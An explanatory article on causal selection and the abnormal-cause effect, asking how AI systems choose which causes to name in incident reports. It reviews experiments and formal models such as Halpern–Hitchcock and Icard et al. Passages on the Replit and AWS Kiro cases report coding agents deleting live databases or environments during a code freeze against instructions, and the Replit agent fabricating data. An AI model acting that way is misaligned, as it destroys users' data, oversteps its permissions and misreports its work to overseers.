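# Causal Selection and the Abnormal-Cause Effect in AI Explanations of Incidents

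## What causal selection is and where incident reports do it

Causal selection is singling out one or a few of the factors that contributed to an outcome as "the cause". A fire needs fuel and oxygen as well as a spark, yet people who explain a fire usually name the spark. People tend to select factors that were unusual or that broke a rule, which psychologists call the abnormal-cause effect or abnormal selection. AI systems now diagnose software faults, draft incident reports and answer questions about their own mistakes, and each of these tasks requires choosing which causes to mention.

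### One loss, two causes

In an invented incident, a company uses an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes code and runs commands. The company has declared a change freeze, a period in which nobody may alter its live systems. During the freeze, the agent runs a script that alters the production database, which holds customer records, and one line of the script deletes a table. This breach of the freeze is factor A. Factor B is that, since launch, the agent's account has had the right to delete any production table. The company granted that right deliberately, its rules permit it, and nobody has thought about it since.

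Suppose that an agent of this kind breaks one freeze in ten, so A has a probability of 0.1, and that nine in ten such accounts hold the delete right, so B has a probability of 0.9. If A and B are independent, both occur in 9% of freezes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), and a company loses data only in those cases.

Under the but-for test, a standard test in law, a factor contributed to a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Both A and B pass. Without A, the delete right goes unused and the table survives. Without B, the agent still breaks the freeze, but the table survives because the database rejects the line that would delete it.

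In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) held that if an event would not have occurred without a certain other event, that other event is one of its causes. He limited his analysis to events in the everyday sense, such as flashes and falls, and a standing permission hardly counts as one. But he allowed that other things can be causes too, and people often speak that way, as when they blame an accident on an icy road.

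A causal factor is any event or condition that helped bring about an outcome. The freeze violation and the delete right are both causal factors of the loss, so giving "the freeze violation" as the cause means choosing between two true causes. The delete right then becomes a background condition, which is a causal factor that was normal or permitted and tends to go unmentioned.

### Are all the causes equal?

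John Stuart Mill thought that such a choice had no philosophical standing. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe 2009) quotes him as writing that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that nobody has a right to call only one of them the cause. Lewis held a similar view. He wrote that people may select the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or just those they want to talk about. He called these "principles of invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss them, because he wanted to know what makes something one of the causes at all.

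Philosophers call a concept of causation egalitarian if it draws no such distinctions. Bebb and Beebee (2024), in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, point out that on this view the causes of an email being sent include the sender's click on "send", but also the electricity supply, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. An egalitarian report on the lost table would have to mention the invention of the database. Nobody could list every cause, so every real report selects some of them.

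In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré agreed that a house fire would not have happened without oxygen, and that ordinary people would still refuse to call oxygen its cause. But they denied that this refusal was arbitrary. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies two main principles behind their view. People distinguish the abnormal from the normal, and they distinguish a free, deliberate human action from every other condition. In their account, an abnormal factor makes the difference between the accident and things going on as usual.

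The first principle picks out the freeze violation. The second is harder to apply because Hart and Honoré had in mind human beings who intend the result, and the agent is not human. The only deliberate human act in the story is granting the delete right, and whoever granted it intended no loss.

Lewis could accept every regularity that Hart and Honoré described and still maintain that it concerns people's interests, not causation itself. But the suspicion that selection is arbitrary has become difficult to defend. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, argues that experiments have revealed regular patterns in selection, and that these often serve a sensible purpose. He still accepts part of the egalitarian view, namely that people need a prior, unselective notion of relevance before they can select among relevant factors. Ordinary speakers may apply that notion less often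 than philosophers expect. In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues found people reluctant to call a driver with a green light even "one of the causes" of a collision.

### What "abnormal" means

Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish two senses of the word "norm". A statistical norm is what usually happens, such as the typical temperature for the time of year. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen, such as the rule in many seminars against interrupting the speaker. Prescriptive norms include moral standards, laws, company policies, and standards for how a machine or bodily organ should work. They suggest that people blend all these norms into a single impression of how normal an event was.

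The freeze violation is abnormal in both senses because it is rare and forbidden, while the delete right is normal in both. The incident is therefore a clear example, but it can't show which kind of norm influences a judge, human or machine. Testing that would require a case where the two kinds of norm conflict, such as a freeze that every engineer in the company ignores, so that violating it is forbidden but common.

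What counts as normal also depends on what a case is compared with. Hart and Honoré imagined a fire in a laboratory that takes special care to exclude oxygen, where one might well say that oxygen was the cause. Similarly, in the database story, the agent's delete right would be the abnormal condition if the company gave its other agents read-only accounts and treated freezes as a formality.

Which cause people select also depends on who is asking. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, repeats Hart and Honoré's example of a famine in India, which a peasant may attribute to drought and a world food authority may attribute to the government's failure to build up reserves. Similarly, a security auditor who has seen a hundred companies may be surprised by a permission that the agent's own team no longer notices. Lipton doubts that abnormality can account for all such cases. The drought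 and the missing reserves would both explain the famine even if both were common, so the two inquirers must differ in something besides what they find unusual.

### How the causes combine

The invented incident has a conjunctive structure because the loss needs both A and B. Woodward's example is a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike, which is rare, and dry leaves, which are common. In a disjunctive structure, any one of the factors is enough. Honoré's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation in the Law* (2005), describes two contractors who independently fail to deliver essential building supplies on time. Either failure alone would have delayed the work.

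The but-for test fails here. If only one contractor had failed, the delay would still have happened, so the test appears to rule out both failures as causes. Some legal theorists therefore ask instead whether the factor was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each contractor's failure qualifies because it belongs to a set that would have delayed the building even without the other's failure. The database incident would become disjunctive if two agents, each with the delete right, sent the same deletion at the same moment. The difference in structure matters because people's preference for the abnormal factor reverses in disjunctive cases.

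### One event or a general rule

"The freeze violation caused this loss" is a claim about a particular event, while "Freeze violations cause data loss" is a general claim. Lewis noted that general claims of this form are ambiguous. This one could mean that some freeze violations have caused data loss, that every data loss was caused by a freeze violation, or that every freeze violation causes data loss. The last reading is false on the numbers above, because in one violation in ten the account cannot delete anything.

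Those numbers also give very different loss rates for the two factors. Nine in ten freeze violations end in a loss, while an account with the delete right suffers a loss in only one freeze out of ten. That difference matters for writing a general policy, but the loss on the day still depended on both factors.

Incident reports switch between the two kinds of claim because they serve several purposes at once. Honoré's entry distinguishes three uses of the word "cause": to predict what will follow from certain conditions, to explain something that has already happened, and to fix responsibility for it. A form with a single box marked "root cause" has to serve all three, even though prediction requires the whole set of conditions and the other two require a selection from it.

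### Naming something that was not a cause

Suppose that the agent's script also triggered a log warning about an outdated software library when it started. The warning is unusual, looks alarming, and appears seconds before the deletion, but it is harmless. The script caused both the warning and the deletion, and it would have deleted the table even without the warning.

A report that names the warning as the cause makes an identification error, meaning that it names as a cause something that did not contribute to the outcome. Lewis listed other non-causes that can be mistaken for causes. One is the pre-empted cause, which would have produced the outcome if the real cause had not done so first. A clean-up job due to delete the same table at midnight would be an example.

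Selection and identification error are easy to confuse because an unusual event attracts attention whether or not it contributed to the incident. An investigator who suspects an identification error has to show that the named factor made no contribution. Establishing selection requires a list of the real causal factors, which the investigator compares with the report to see what it leaves out. A test that accepts only "freeze violation" as the right answer would mark "delete right" as wrong, even though the delete right was a real cause.

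A selective statement can become false if it also denies the other causes. A dispute over an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows how easily this can happen. According to CRN's summary in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the interruption was due to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. It argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action.

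That argument is about what could happen in general. It doesn't settle whether the agent's action made a difference in this case. Gizmodo replied roughly that way, pointing out that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent did. If the Financial Times had the facts right, Amazon was fair to select "misconfigured access controls" but wrong to say "not AI". Amazon had chosen the factor that resembles B, but by calling the controls *mis*configured, it presented them as a departure from how things ought to be, so even this choice fits the abnormal-cause effect.

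### Where an AI system can select

An incident at the software company Replit in July 2025 resembled the invented one. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands and violated explicit instructions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so an important part of the repair addressed what the agent could access rather than the broken rule it had cited.

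Answering "why did you do that?" is only the last of several points at which an AI system may select. In the order in which they usually come, with the invented incident as the example, they are:

1. Filtering the data. A monitoring tool that passes on only the last hour of logs, or only unusual entries, will include the script and omit a permission that dates from launch.
2. Diagnosing. A model that has to return one root cause must drop either A or B, even if it has seen both.
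3. Assigning responsibility, which may fall on the agent that ran the script or on the people who set up its account.
4. Drafting the report, where the writer decides what goes into the title and what goes under "contributing factors".
5. Summarising. A manager who has time for two sentences may never learn that the delete right existed.
6. Explaining itself, when a user asks the agent for its reasons.

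A factor left out early is hard to recover later, which complicates the evidence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Replit case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), has a summary labelled "AI generated". The summary mentions the ignored instructions, the deletion and the fabricated data, but it refers to safeguards only in general terms and does not mention the lack of separation between databases. The entry also refers to "permanent data loss", which looks like a factual error, since according to Fortune Lemkin was able to recover the data.

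The model that wrote the summary may not be the source of the omission, because it may have repeated a selection that someone else made. The people who described the case had already stressed the freeze, and the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page also has a headline about unauthorised commands during a freeze. To find out whether a model itself selects among causes, a researcher has to know that both factors were in the material it was given.

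## How abnormality changes people's causal judgments

In the Replit case, nobody controlled what each writer had read. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing an incident and telling participants about every causal factor. They vary how abnormal one factor is and record which factor participants call the cause. Participants know how the outcome came about, so a change in their answers reflects how they select a cause rather than a mistake about what happened.

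### A rule that everybody breaks

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) reprints the story they used. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated emails. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take one. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

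Participants then rated how much they agreed that Professor Smith had caused the problem, and how much they agreed that the assistant had. They agreed much more strongly about the professor. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) point out in *Cause by Omission and Norm* that the two people differ only in that the professor broke a rule. Professors routinely take pens, so his action was forbidden but common, like violating a freeze that every engineer ignores. A prescriptive norm can therefore influence causal selection even when neither factor is statistically unusual.

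Researchers have disagreed about whether rarity alone, with no rule involved, has the same effect on causal judgments. In *Two types of typicality* (2012), Sytsma, Livengood and Rose distinguished two kinds of statistical norm, ran new studies on the pen story, and concluded that the consensus view was "badly mistaken". A game of chance is a clearer test than the pen story because it doesn't involve a broken rule or a culprit.

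### Rarity without a rule

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, studied causal judgments using a casino game. Joe blindly draws a ball from each of two boxes. In the first experiment, he needs two balls to win a dollar, a green one from the left box and a blue one from the right (a conjunctive structure). He draws both and wins. Participants could see how many balls in each box had the winning colour, and they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that drawing the green ball had caused him to win. The researchers varied the probability of drawing the winning colour from each box independently, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, which made a hundred versions of the game. They collected 4,964 ratings from 999 people, or about fifty for each version.

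The second experiment, with 1,013 people, changed only the rule, so that either ball was enough to win (a disjunctive structure). Joe drew both. Four patterns appeared across the two experiments.

| Rule of the game | What becomes rarer | Rating of the green ball | Name of the pattern | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls needed | Green | Rises | Abnormal inflation | −0.02 |
| Both balls needed | Blue | Falls | Supersession | 0.03 |
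| Either ball enough | Green | Falls | Abnormal deflation | 0.01 |
| Either ball enough | Blue | Rises | Reverse supersession | −0.005 |

A negative slope means that the rating of the green ball fell as the ball in the second column became more likely. (The paper's own summary table has the two directions for the blue ball the wrong way round, but its text and its regression results agree with those given here.)

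Abnormal inflation is the graded version of the effect in the lightning and dry leaves example. Morris and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a professor needs approval from two committees to get new computers, and both approve. People agreed more strongly that the budget committee's approval caused her to get the computers when that committee almost never approves anything than when it almost always does.

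In supersession, one factor's abnormality makes another factor seem less of a cause, even though that other factor is unchanged. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Causal superseding* with an 1870 court case, Carter v. Towne. The defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it in a place they knew the child could reach, and the child found it and was injured. The court decided that the seller was not the cause of the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Kominsky and colleagues suggest that the sale seems less of a cause because it was enough to produce the injury only in combination with that negligence, and people can easily imagine the negligence not happening.

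Their first experiment tested this on 60 people, using two versions of a story in which the outcome required both Bill's and Sue's actions. Sue's action was harmless and the same in both versions, while Bill's was neutral in one and morally wrong in the other. People rated Sue as less of a cause when Bill had done wrong. The outcome was neutral, so they had no need to excuse Sue from causing something bad. A later experiment found the same effect with non-moral norms.

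*Normality and actual causal strength* (2017), by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, predicted abnormal deflation from a formal model and then confirmed it in two studies. When either committee could approve the computers on its own and both did, people gave the stingy committee less credit than a generous one. The casino game produced the same reversal, though the slope was about half that of abnormal inflation.

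Reverse supersession is the least well supported of the four effects, and Morris and colleagues themselves advise caution about it. Two previous papers had found no effect of the other factor in disjunctive cases. In the casino game, the effect came mostly from the versions in which the blue ball was certain, and it was tiny without them.

None of these effects turns a cause into a non-cause. In the conjunctive game, about 70% of the average ratings lay between 4 and 6 on the nine-point scale, but only a fifth of individual ratings did, so individuals disagreed far more than the averages suggest. The claim that "people" name the rare factor therefore describes a shift in widely scattered opinions.

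The ratings changed fairly steadily with probability until one of the draws became certain. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the green ball's average rating was 0.27 when Joe was certain to draw it, whereas the trend in the other versions predicted 0.41 to 0.44. When the blue ball was certain instead, the green ball's rating was 0.70, against a predicted 0.53 to 0.55. The green ball's probability then no longer affected its rating, unless that draw was certain too. People seem to leave a factor that is always present out of the comparison and credit the outcome to the other factor, whatever its probability.

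When an outcome requires two factors, breaking a norm raises a factor's causal rating more if the other factor also breaks one. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) report this in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*. They studied moral norms in 1,000 people and norms of proper functioning, meaning how a device ought to work, in 3,000.

### Things that nobody did

Incidents often involve an omission, such as a backup that nobody made. Omissions are an extreme case of the selection problem because there are so many of them. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard open with the example of Mary, who agrees to water a houseplant while her friend Sam is away but doesn't, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if George Bush had watered it, yet nobody says that his failure killed it.

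They tested the idea with other stories. In one, 58 people read about an invented ball game in which a player doesn't warn his teammate about an opponent, who then knocks the teammate out. When the rules allowed the two to talk, 72% agreed that the player's silence had caused the teammate to go out. When the rules forbade it, 24% did. In another story, read by 65 people, a machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate has oiled it. Oiling it was Janet's job. When Kate was her backup, 92% said that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown, and when Kate had no such duty, 21% did. About 95% said Janet's failure caused it in both versions, so people readily accepted two causes when both women had neglected a duty.

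These figures show a stronger effect than the casino results. Most participants denied that the permitted omission was a cause at all, although the outcome depended on it just as much.

People answering surveys like these may be guessing what the experimenter wants to hear. Henne and colleagues therefore gave 136 people a version of the machine story that said Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down. Participants later had to type the missing verb from memory. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered "caused", compared with 48% when she was not. Nobody had asked them for an opinion about causes, so this result is harder to attribute to politeness or a misreading of the question.

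### Balls, paddles and the future

In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) showed participants animations of physical objects interacting, with no people involved. They found the same patterns as in the written stories about agents who act immorally.

In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the causes of outcomes that had not happened yet. In their videos, two balls collide, and one heads for a goal past a forked tube and a movable paddle. Before each video, participants learned a norm, for instance that the balls should not collide or that the paddle should block the tube. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose from a list what would cause it to get there. In three experiments, with 275, 359 and 365 people, they chose the collision or the paddle's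 behaviour more often when it broke the norm. The effect might therefore influence risk assessments as well as incident reports.

A norm about a paddle is odd and might have led participants to think of the objects as agents, so a fourth experiment, with 211 people, replaced the stated norm with experience. Some participants first watched five videos in which the balls never collided, and others watched five in which the paddle always blocked the way. In the test video, the balls collided and the paddle stayed still, and people tended to select as the cause whichever of these differed from what they had seen. Half of the participants had also learned that people were steering the balls, which now had faces. This made them more inclined to call the collision intentional, but it had no clear effect on which cause they selected. However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect with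 a sample of this size, and the test for whether the faces changed the effect of the norm was not far from significance.

### When the last event wins

People also tend to favour the last event before the outcome. In the third video experiment, participants selected more recent events more often, whether or not those events broke the norm. The last event in an incident is often the one that broke a rule, so the two tendencies are hard to separate in real cases.

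Reuter and colleagues compared how timing and rules affect causal judgments. They gave each of 2,022 people one of eighteen versions of a story about two employees, Alice and Zoe. Whenever both are logged in to their company's central computer, the computer sends an empty email to an address that does not exist. Nobody in the company knows this. The researchers asked 1,283 of the participants who had caused the email to be sent. When the two logged in at the same moment and no rule applied, 81.5% answered "both". When one logged in later, about 44% named that person and 40% said "both".

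The researchers then added a rule that only Alice may log in during the morning. When Zoe broke the rule and the two logged in at the same time, 80% named Zoe as the sole cause. When Zoe broke the rule first and Alice then completed the pair with a permitted login, 62.7% still named Zoe alone, and 14.7% named Alice. A broken rule can evidently outweigh people's tendency to name the latest event as the cause, at least when only the earlier person has broken a rule.

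The rule in this story was meant to keep somebody free to answer the phone and had nothing to do with the email. Zoe's login was a real causal factor, so naming her isn't an identification error, but the fact that made people single her out had no bearing on how the outcome came about. Something similar could happen if a coding agent deleted a table while breaching a policy on, say, log formatting.

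The harm done also affected people's answers. When the simultaneous logins deleted important customer emails and nobody had broken a rule, the share answering "neither" rose from 11% to 43%. If people were looking for a culprit, we would expect harm to make them more likely to name someone.

### Children often pick the normal cause

If understanding causes were enough to produce the abnormal-cause effect, children who understand a device should show it. *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (Ozdemir and Walker, 2025) tested 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults. The first device was a music box powered by spinning stars. One star always worked, and another worked half the time. A big box needed both stars to spin, while a small box needed only one. Participants saw either both stars spin and the music play, or both stars fail and no music play. They then had to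 say which star explained the result.

As earlier studies would predict, adults chose the less expected event 78% of the time in conjunctive cases and the more expected one 79% of the time in disjunctive cases. But 31 of the 32 children chose the normal cause, whatever the structure. In a second experiment, in which no star was perfectly reliable, 30 of 32 children did the same. The children had passed questions about how the boxes worked, so they did not simply misunderstand the device. They may have matched good stars with music and bad stars with silence.

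In a third experiment, the children could see the mechanism, in which fans pushed balls that knocked another ball towards a goal. In conjunctive cases, 43% chose the abnormal cause, no different from chance, and in disjunctive cases, 94% chose the normal cause. This is closer to the adult pattern but still some way from it.

Broken rules seem to affect children's causal judgments at an earlier age than rare events do. Ozdemir and Walker describe a 2016 study by Samland and colleagues, who adapted the pen story so that a bear is allowed to take pens and a hedgehog is not. Five-year-olds and adults both named the hedgehog as the cause, but only the children still did so when the hedgehog did not know the rule. A judge can thus be sensitive to broken rules without being sensitive to rare events, so a test of one kind of norm does not show how the judge treats the other.

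### Choosing more than one cause

Many of the children first answered "both", and chose a single star or fan only when the experimenter pressed them. Adults could rarely answer "both", because most experiments ask them to pick one factor or to rate each factor alone. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) also asked about combinations in *Plural Causes*. In their first experiment, a player draws a ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 5% in one urn, 50% in another and 95% in the third. The player draws a coloured ball from all three, and participants rate each draw and each pair of draws as an explanation of the win.

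Among single draws, the 356 participants included in the analysis gave the highest rating to the one from the urn with the 50% chance. They gave similar, lower ratings to the rare draw and the near-certain one. A two-out-of-three rule is neither conjunctive nor disjunctive, and under it participants did not rate the most abnormal factor highest. Real incidents have the same form when several safeguards fail and any two failures are enough to cause the incident.

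Among pairs, people preferred the 50% and 95% urns together. Adding up their ratings of single draws can't explain this preference, because the rare urn and the 95% urn scored about the same alone and so should have been equally good partners for the 50% urn. People seem to have judged each pair as a unit. They also rated pairs above single draws overall, perhaps because a pair explains more fully what happened. The habit of naming one cause may therefore depend partly on how the question is asked, and a form with one box for the "root cause" would encourage it.

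A second experiment, with 311 people in the analysis, used a game with two separate routes to winning, each needing two balls of the same colour. Participants tended to dislike explanations that combined a ball from one route with a ball from the other. Their explanations of losing did not mirror their explanations of winning. This matters for incidents because people often know what a system needs to work and must infer from that why it failed.

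### What to expect in incident reports

In the invented database incident, the loss required both the rare freeze violation and the common delete right. Abnormal inflation should raise the violation's causal rating and supersession should lower the delete right's, so both effects increase the difference between them. Because the violation also came last, most people should name it as the cause. An engineer who sees the delete right as always present should name the violation even more readily, just as participants more readily named the green ball when the blue one was certain. For that engineer, the rarity of freeze violations would hardly matter if the casino results carry over.

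Few readers should call the missing safeguard a cause, but for a different reason. Nobody at the company restricted the agent's account, but no rule required anyone to. Judging by the ball game and the unoiled machine, about a quarter of readers or fewer would call that omission a cause. More would do so if company policy had required read-only accounts, even if the table had been lost in exactly the same way.

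Predictions for disjunctive incidents rest on weaker effects and fewer studies. They also apply only when one cause is permitted and the other forbidden. In another experiment in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, 121 people read about two roommates who each took a dollar from a shared jar against the rules, which left a third unable to buy milk. When either theft alone would have stopped her, so that neither was necessary, people still rated each roommate's action above 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 when both thefts were needed.

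Suppose the agent and an authorised clean-up job both delete the table at the same moment, the agent in breach of the freeze. Either command would have been enough on its own. Abnormal deflation should lower the rating of the forbidden deletion, and people should tend to name the routine job as the cause. A person or model that named the forbidden deletion both here and in the original incident would be responding to the broken rule, but not to how the causes combined.

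## Formal models that predict which cause people pick

Most adults tend to name the rule-breaker as the cause when an outcome needs two factors, and the rule-follower when either factor would do. They can't simply be looking for whoever broke a rule, and psychologists and philosophers have built several formal models of what they might be doing instead. In these models, people judge a cause by imagining other ways the events could have gone, and they imagine likely or proper alternatives more often than odd or improper ones. A factor counts as the cause to the extent that the outcome changes with it across those alternatives. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller made a similar observation in 1986, that people who mentally undo an event usually change something exceptional and leave the routine parts alone.

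In the invented database incident, people can easily imagine the agent obeying the freeze, which it does nine times in ten, and the table surviving as a result. Removing the agent's permission to delete would also have saved the table, but few people would think of that. Most of the models turn this difference into a causal strength, a graded score for how much a factor counts as the cause of a particular outcome.

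### The incident as an equation

The models start from a small set of equations. Let A be 1 if the agent breaks the freeze and 0 if it doesn't, let B be 1 if the account has the delete right, and let L be 1 if the company loses the table. Then L = min(A, B), which is 1 only when A and B are both 1. In the disjunctive variant, the agent and an authorised clean-up job delete the table at the same moment, so A stands for the agent's deletion, B stands for the job's, and L = max(A, B).

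Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, which works in only one direction. Setting A to 0 by hand, which they call an intervention, makes L equal 0, but setting L to 0, say by restoring the table from a backup, does not change A.

Whoever writes a model's equations also decides which events it can identify as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock's model of a forest fire has no variable for unattended campfires, so nobody can use it to conclude that a campfire caused the fire. If a model of the database incident left out B, the freeze violation would be the only candidate cause, however carefully someone then reasoned about which cause to select.

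The equation alone can't predict which cause people will pick, because A and B play the same part in it. Halpern and Hitchcock use two stories to show that equations like this are not enough. In one, lightning and an arsonist's match both occur, and either would be enough to start a fire. In the other, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The two stories have the same equations, because either the absence of poison or the antidote would have been enough for survival. Yet people call the match a cause of the fire and would mostly deny that the antidote saved the victim.

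### Ranking causes by how normal the alternative is

Halpern, a computer scientist, and Hitchcock, a philosopher, add a ranking of worlds from more to less normal. A world is one full set of values for the variables, such as "no violation, delete right, no loss". Showing that a factor was a cause requires a witness, which is a world where the factor is different and the outcome doesn't happen. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. They predict that people will prefer the cause with the most normal witness.

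The witness for the freeze violation is a world where the agent keeps its delete right but leaves the database alone, as on an ordinary day at the company. The witness for the delete right is a world where the agent breaks the freeze from an account that can't delete anything. That world is less normal than the incident because it adds an unusual account to the rare violation. This witness therefore doesn't count, so the delete right is not a cause in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory. They reach the same conclusion about the oxygen in an ordinary fire.

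That sounds like a mistake, because the table would have survived without the right. They answer that the equation already records this dependence and is the objective part. The everyday word "cause" is more selective, and norms belong in its definition. One of the paper's referees worried that a typical event could then never be a cause if its absence would be atypical. The equation is the better guide for checking what an incident report leaves out.

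Some evidence supports the strict cut-off as a description of what people say. In the pen story, participants gave the professor an average rating of 2.2 and the assistant −1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3, so on balance they denied that the assistant had caused the problem. Most people also denied that Kate's failure to oil the machine caused the breakdown when oiling it was not her duty. The cut-off predicts this because a world where she oils it anyway is less normal than one where she doesn't.

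The pen ratings also suggest that people compare causes with one another. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose reran the study on a seven-point scale, the professor scored 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When they changed the story to allow professors to take pens, the assistant's score rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

The ranking can also explain why remote causes seem weaker. Halpern and Hitchcock take an Irish case of 1877, in which a lit match ignites rum and destroys a ship, and follow the consequences to the insurer's losses and an executive's suicide. Each step needs an unusual condition, such as rum near the match or an unstable executive. The suicide depends on the match only in worlds where all those conditions hold, so every witness for the match is rather abnormal. For the suicide to depend on the insurer's losses, only the executive's instability is needed,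 so the losses are the better cause. A cause therefore ranks lower when its chain requires more unusual conditions, regardless of how many links the chain has.

Disjunctive cases are harder for this account. If the agent and the clean-up job both delete the table, both deletions have the same witness, the world where neither happens, so ranking witnesses can't favour one deletion over the other. By Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines, that world isn't comparable in normality with the actual one, because removing the forbidden deletion makes it more normal but removing the routine one makes it less so. Neither deletion would then be a cause, yet people favour the normal factor in such cases.

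### Testing for necessity and sufficiency

The measure in *Normality and actual causal strength* uses probabilities instead of a ranking. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe describe it as a procedure. To score factor A:

1. Imagine a case, letting A occur in it with probability P(A).
2. If A doesn't occur, test whether it was necessary. Keep the other factors as they actually were and check that the outcome disappears.
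3. If A does occur, test whether it is sufficient. Let the other factors vary with their own probabilities and check that the outcome follows.
4. Repeat many times. The causal strength of A is the share of cases that pass.

The necessity test is applied to the actual circumstances of the incident, whereas the sufficiency test is whether A would have brought about the outcome in somewhat different circumstances.

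With P(A) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.9, the freeze violation is absent from 900 of 1,000 imagined versions of the database incident. All 900 pass, because the table survives without the violation. The violation is present in the other 100, and 90 of those pass because the account has the delete right. The violation therefore scores 990 out of 1,000, or 0.99. The delete right is absent from only 100 versions, which all pass. It is present in the other 900, but only 90 of those pass, because the agent breaks the freeze in only 90. The delete right therefore scores 190 out of 1,000, or 0.19.

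When the outcome needs both factors, the strength of A is (1 − P(A)) + P(A)P(B). When either factor is enough, neither was necessary in the incident, so every case without A fails the test. Every case with A passes, so the strength of A is P(A). The agent's forbidden deletion then scores 0.1 and the routine clean-up job 0.9.

The known effects follow from these two formulas. The conjunctive score equals 1 − P(A)(1 − P(B)), so it rises as A becomes rarer (abnormal inflation) and falls as B becomes rarer (supersession). The disjunctive score falls as A becomes rarer (abnormal deflation). The conjunctive formula also implies that making A abnormal matters more when B is abnormal too. Icard and colleagues left open what would happen if both factors varied at once, and Gill, Kominsky and colleagues later found the predicted interaction.

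Older measures of causal strength did worse. One of the simplest subtracts the probability of the outcome without the factor from its probability with the factor. In the database incident, this correctly ranks the violation (0.9) above the delete right (0.1). But in a conjunctive case, the score of A always equals P(B), so it stays the same however rare A becomes, and the measure can't produce abnormal inflation. Icard and colleagues found no published measure that reproduced more than two of the three effects then known.

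They did not test whether people sample imagined cases in this way. The formulas could describe people's judgments well even if people form those judgments in another way.

### Scoring a factor by correlation

Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, proposed that people judge a factor's causal role by how much the outcome would vary with it across many imagined cases, much as a scientist computes an effect size. This single score replaces separate tests for necessity and sufficiency. In simple situations, it equals the correlation between the factor and the outcome.

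If the two factors of the database incident are independent, imagined cases come in four kinds:

| Freeze violation | Delete right | Share of cases | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9% | Lost |
| Yes | No | 1% | Survives |
| No | Yes | 81% | Survives |
| No | No | 9% | Survives |

Knowing whether the agent broke the freeze is nearly enough to know whether the company lost the table, because one happens without the other in only 1% of cases. The agent has the delete right without the loss occurring in 81% of cases. If A is one cause and B is the other, the correlation of A with the loss is the square root of P(B)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(A)P(B)), which is about 0.94 for the violation and 0.10 for the delete right. The rates of agreement with the loss, 99% and 19%, equal the necessity-sufficiency scores, as they do in any conjunctive case of this kind, so the two accounts are hard to tell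 apart there.

The correlation and necessity-sufficiency models differ more when a factor is certain. A factor present in every imagined case can't vary with the outcome, so its correlation with the outcome drops to zero, while its necessity-sufficiency score only keeps declining steadily. In the casino game, the green ball's rating fell sharply once Joe was certain to draw it, as the correlation model predicts.

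A factor can correlate with an outcome without causing it. The harmless log warning in the invented incident appears whenever the script runs, so it correlates with the loss as strongly as the violation does. Quillien's full procedure avoids this problem by simulating a case, changing the factor by hand in a copy of that case, and measuring how much the outcome differs between the two. The score is the average of these differences, rescaled by how much the factor and the outcome usually vary. Changing the warning by hand never affects whether the table is lost, so the warning scores zero. Correlation is a safe shortcut only when nothing influences both the factor and the outcome.

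The full procedure still gives some non-causes a positive score. In Quillien's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's gets a positive score because in some imagined cases it would have made the difference. The clean-up job that would have deleted the table at midnight would get a positive score for the same reason.

Halpern and Hitchcock's account handles such cases better because it builds on a definition that Halpern published with Judea Pearl in 2005. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink while a backup stands ready. The death depends on the backup only if we imagine that the first assassin does not act. The definition allows this only if the victim would still die with everything the backup actually did held fixed. The backup poured no poison, so the victim would live in that case, and the backup's readiness is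 not a cause.

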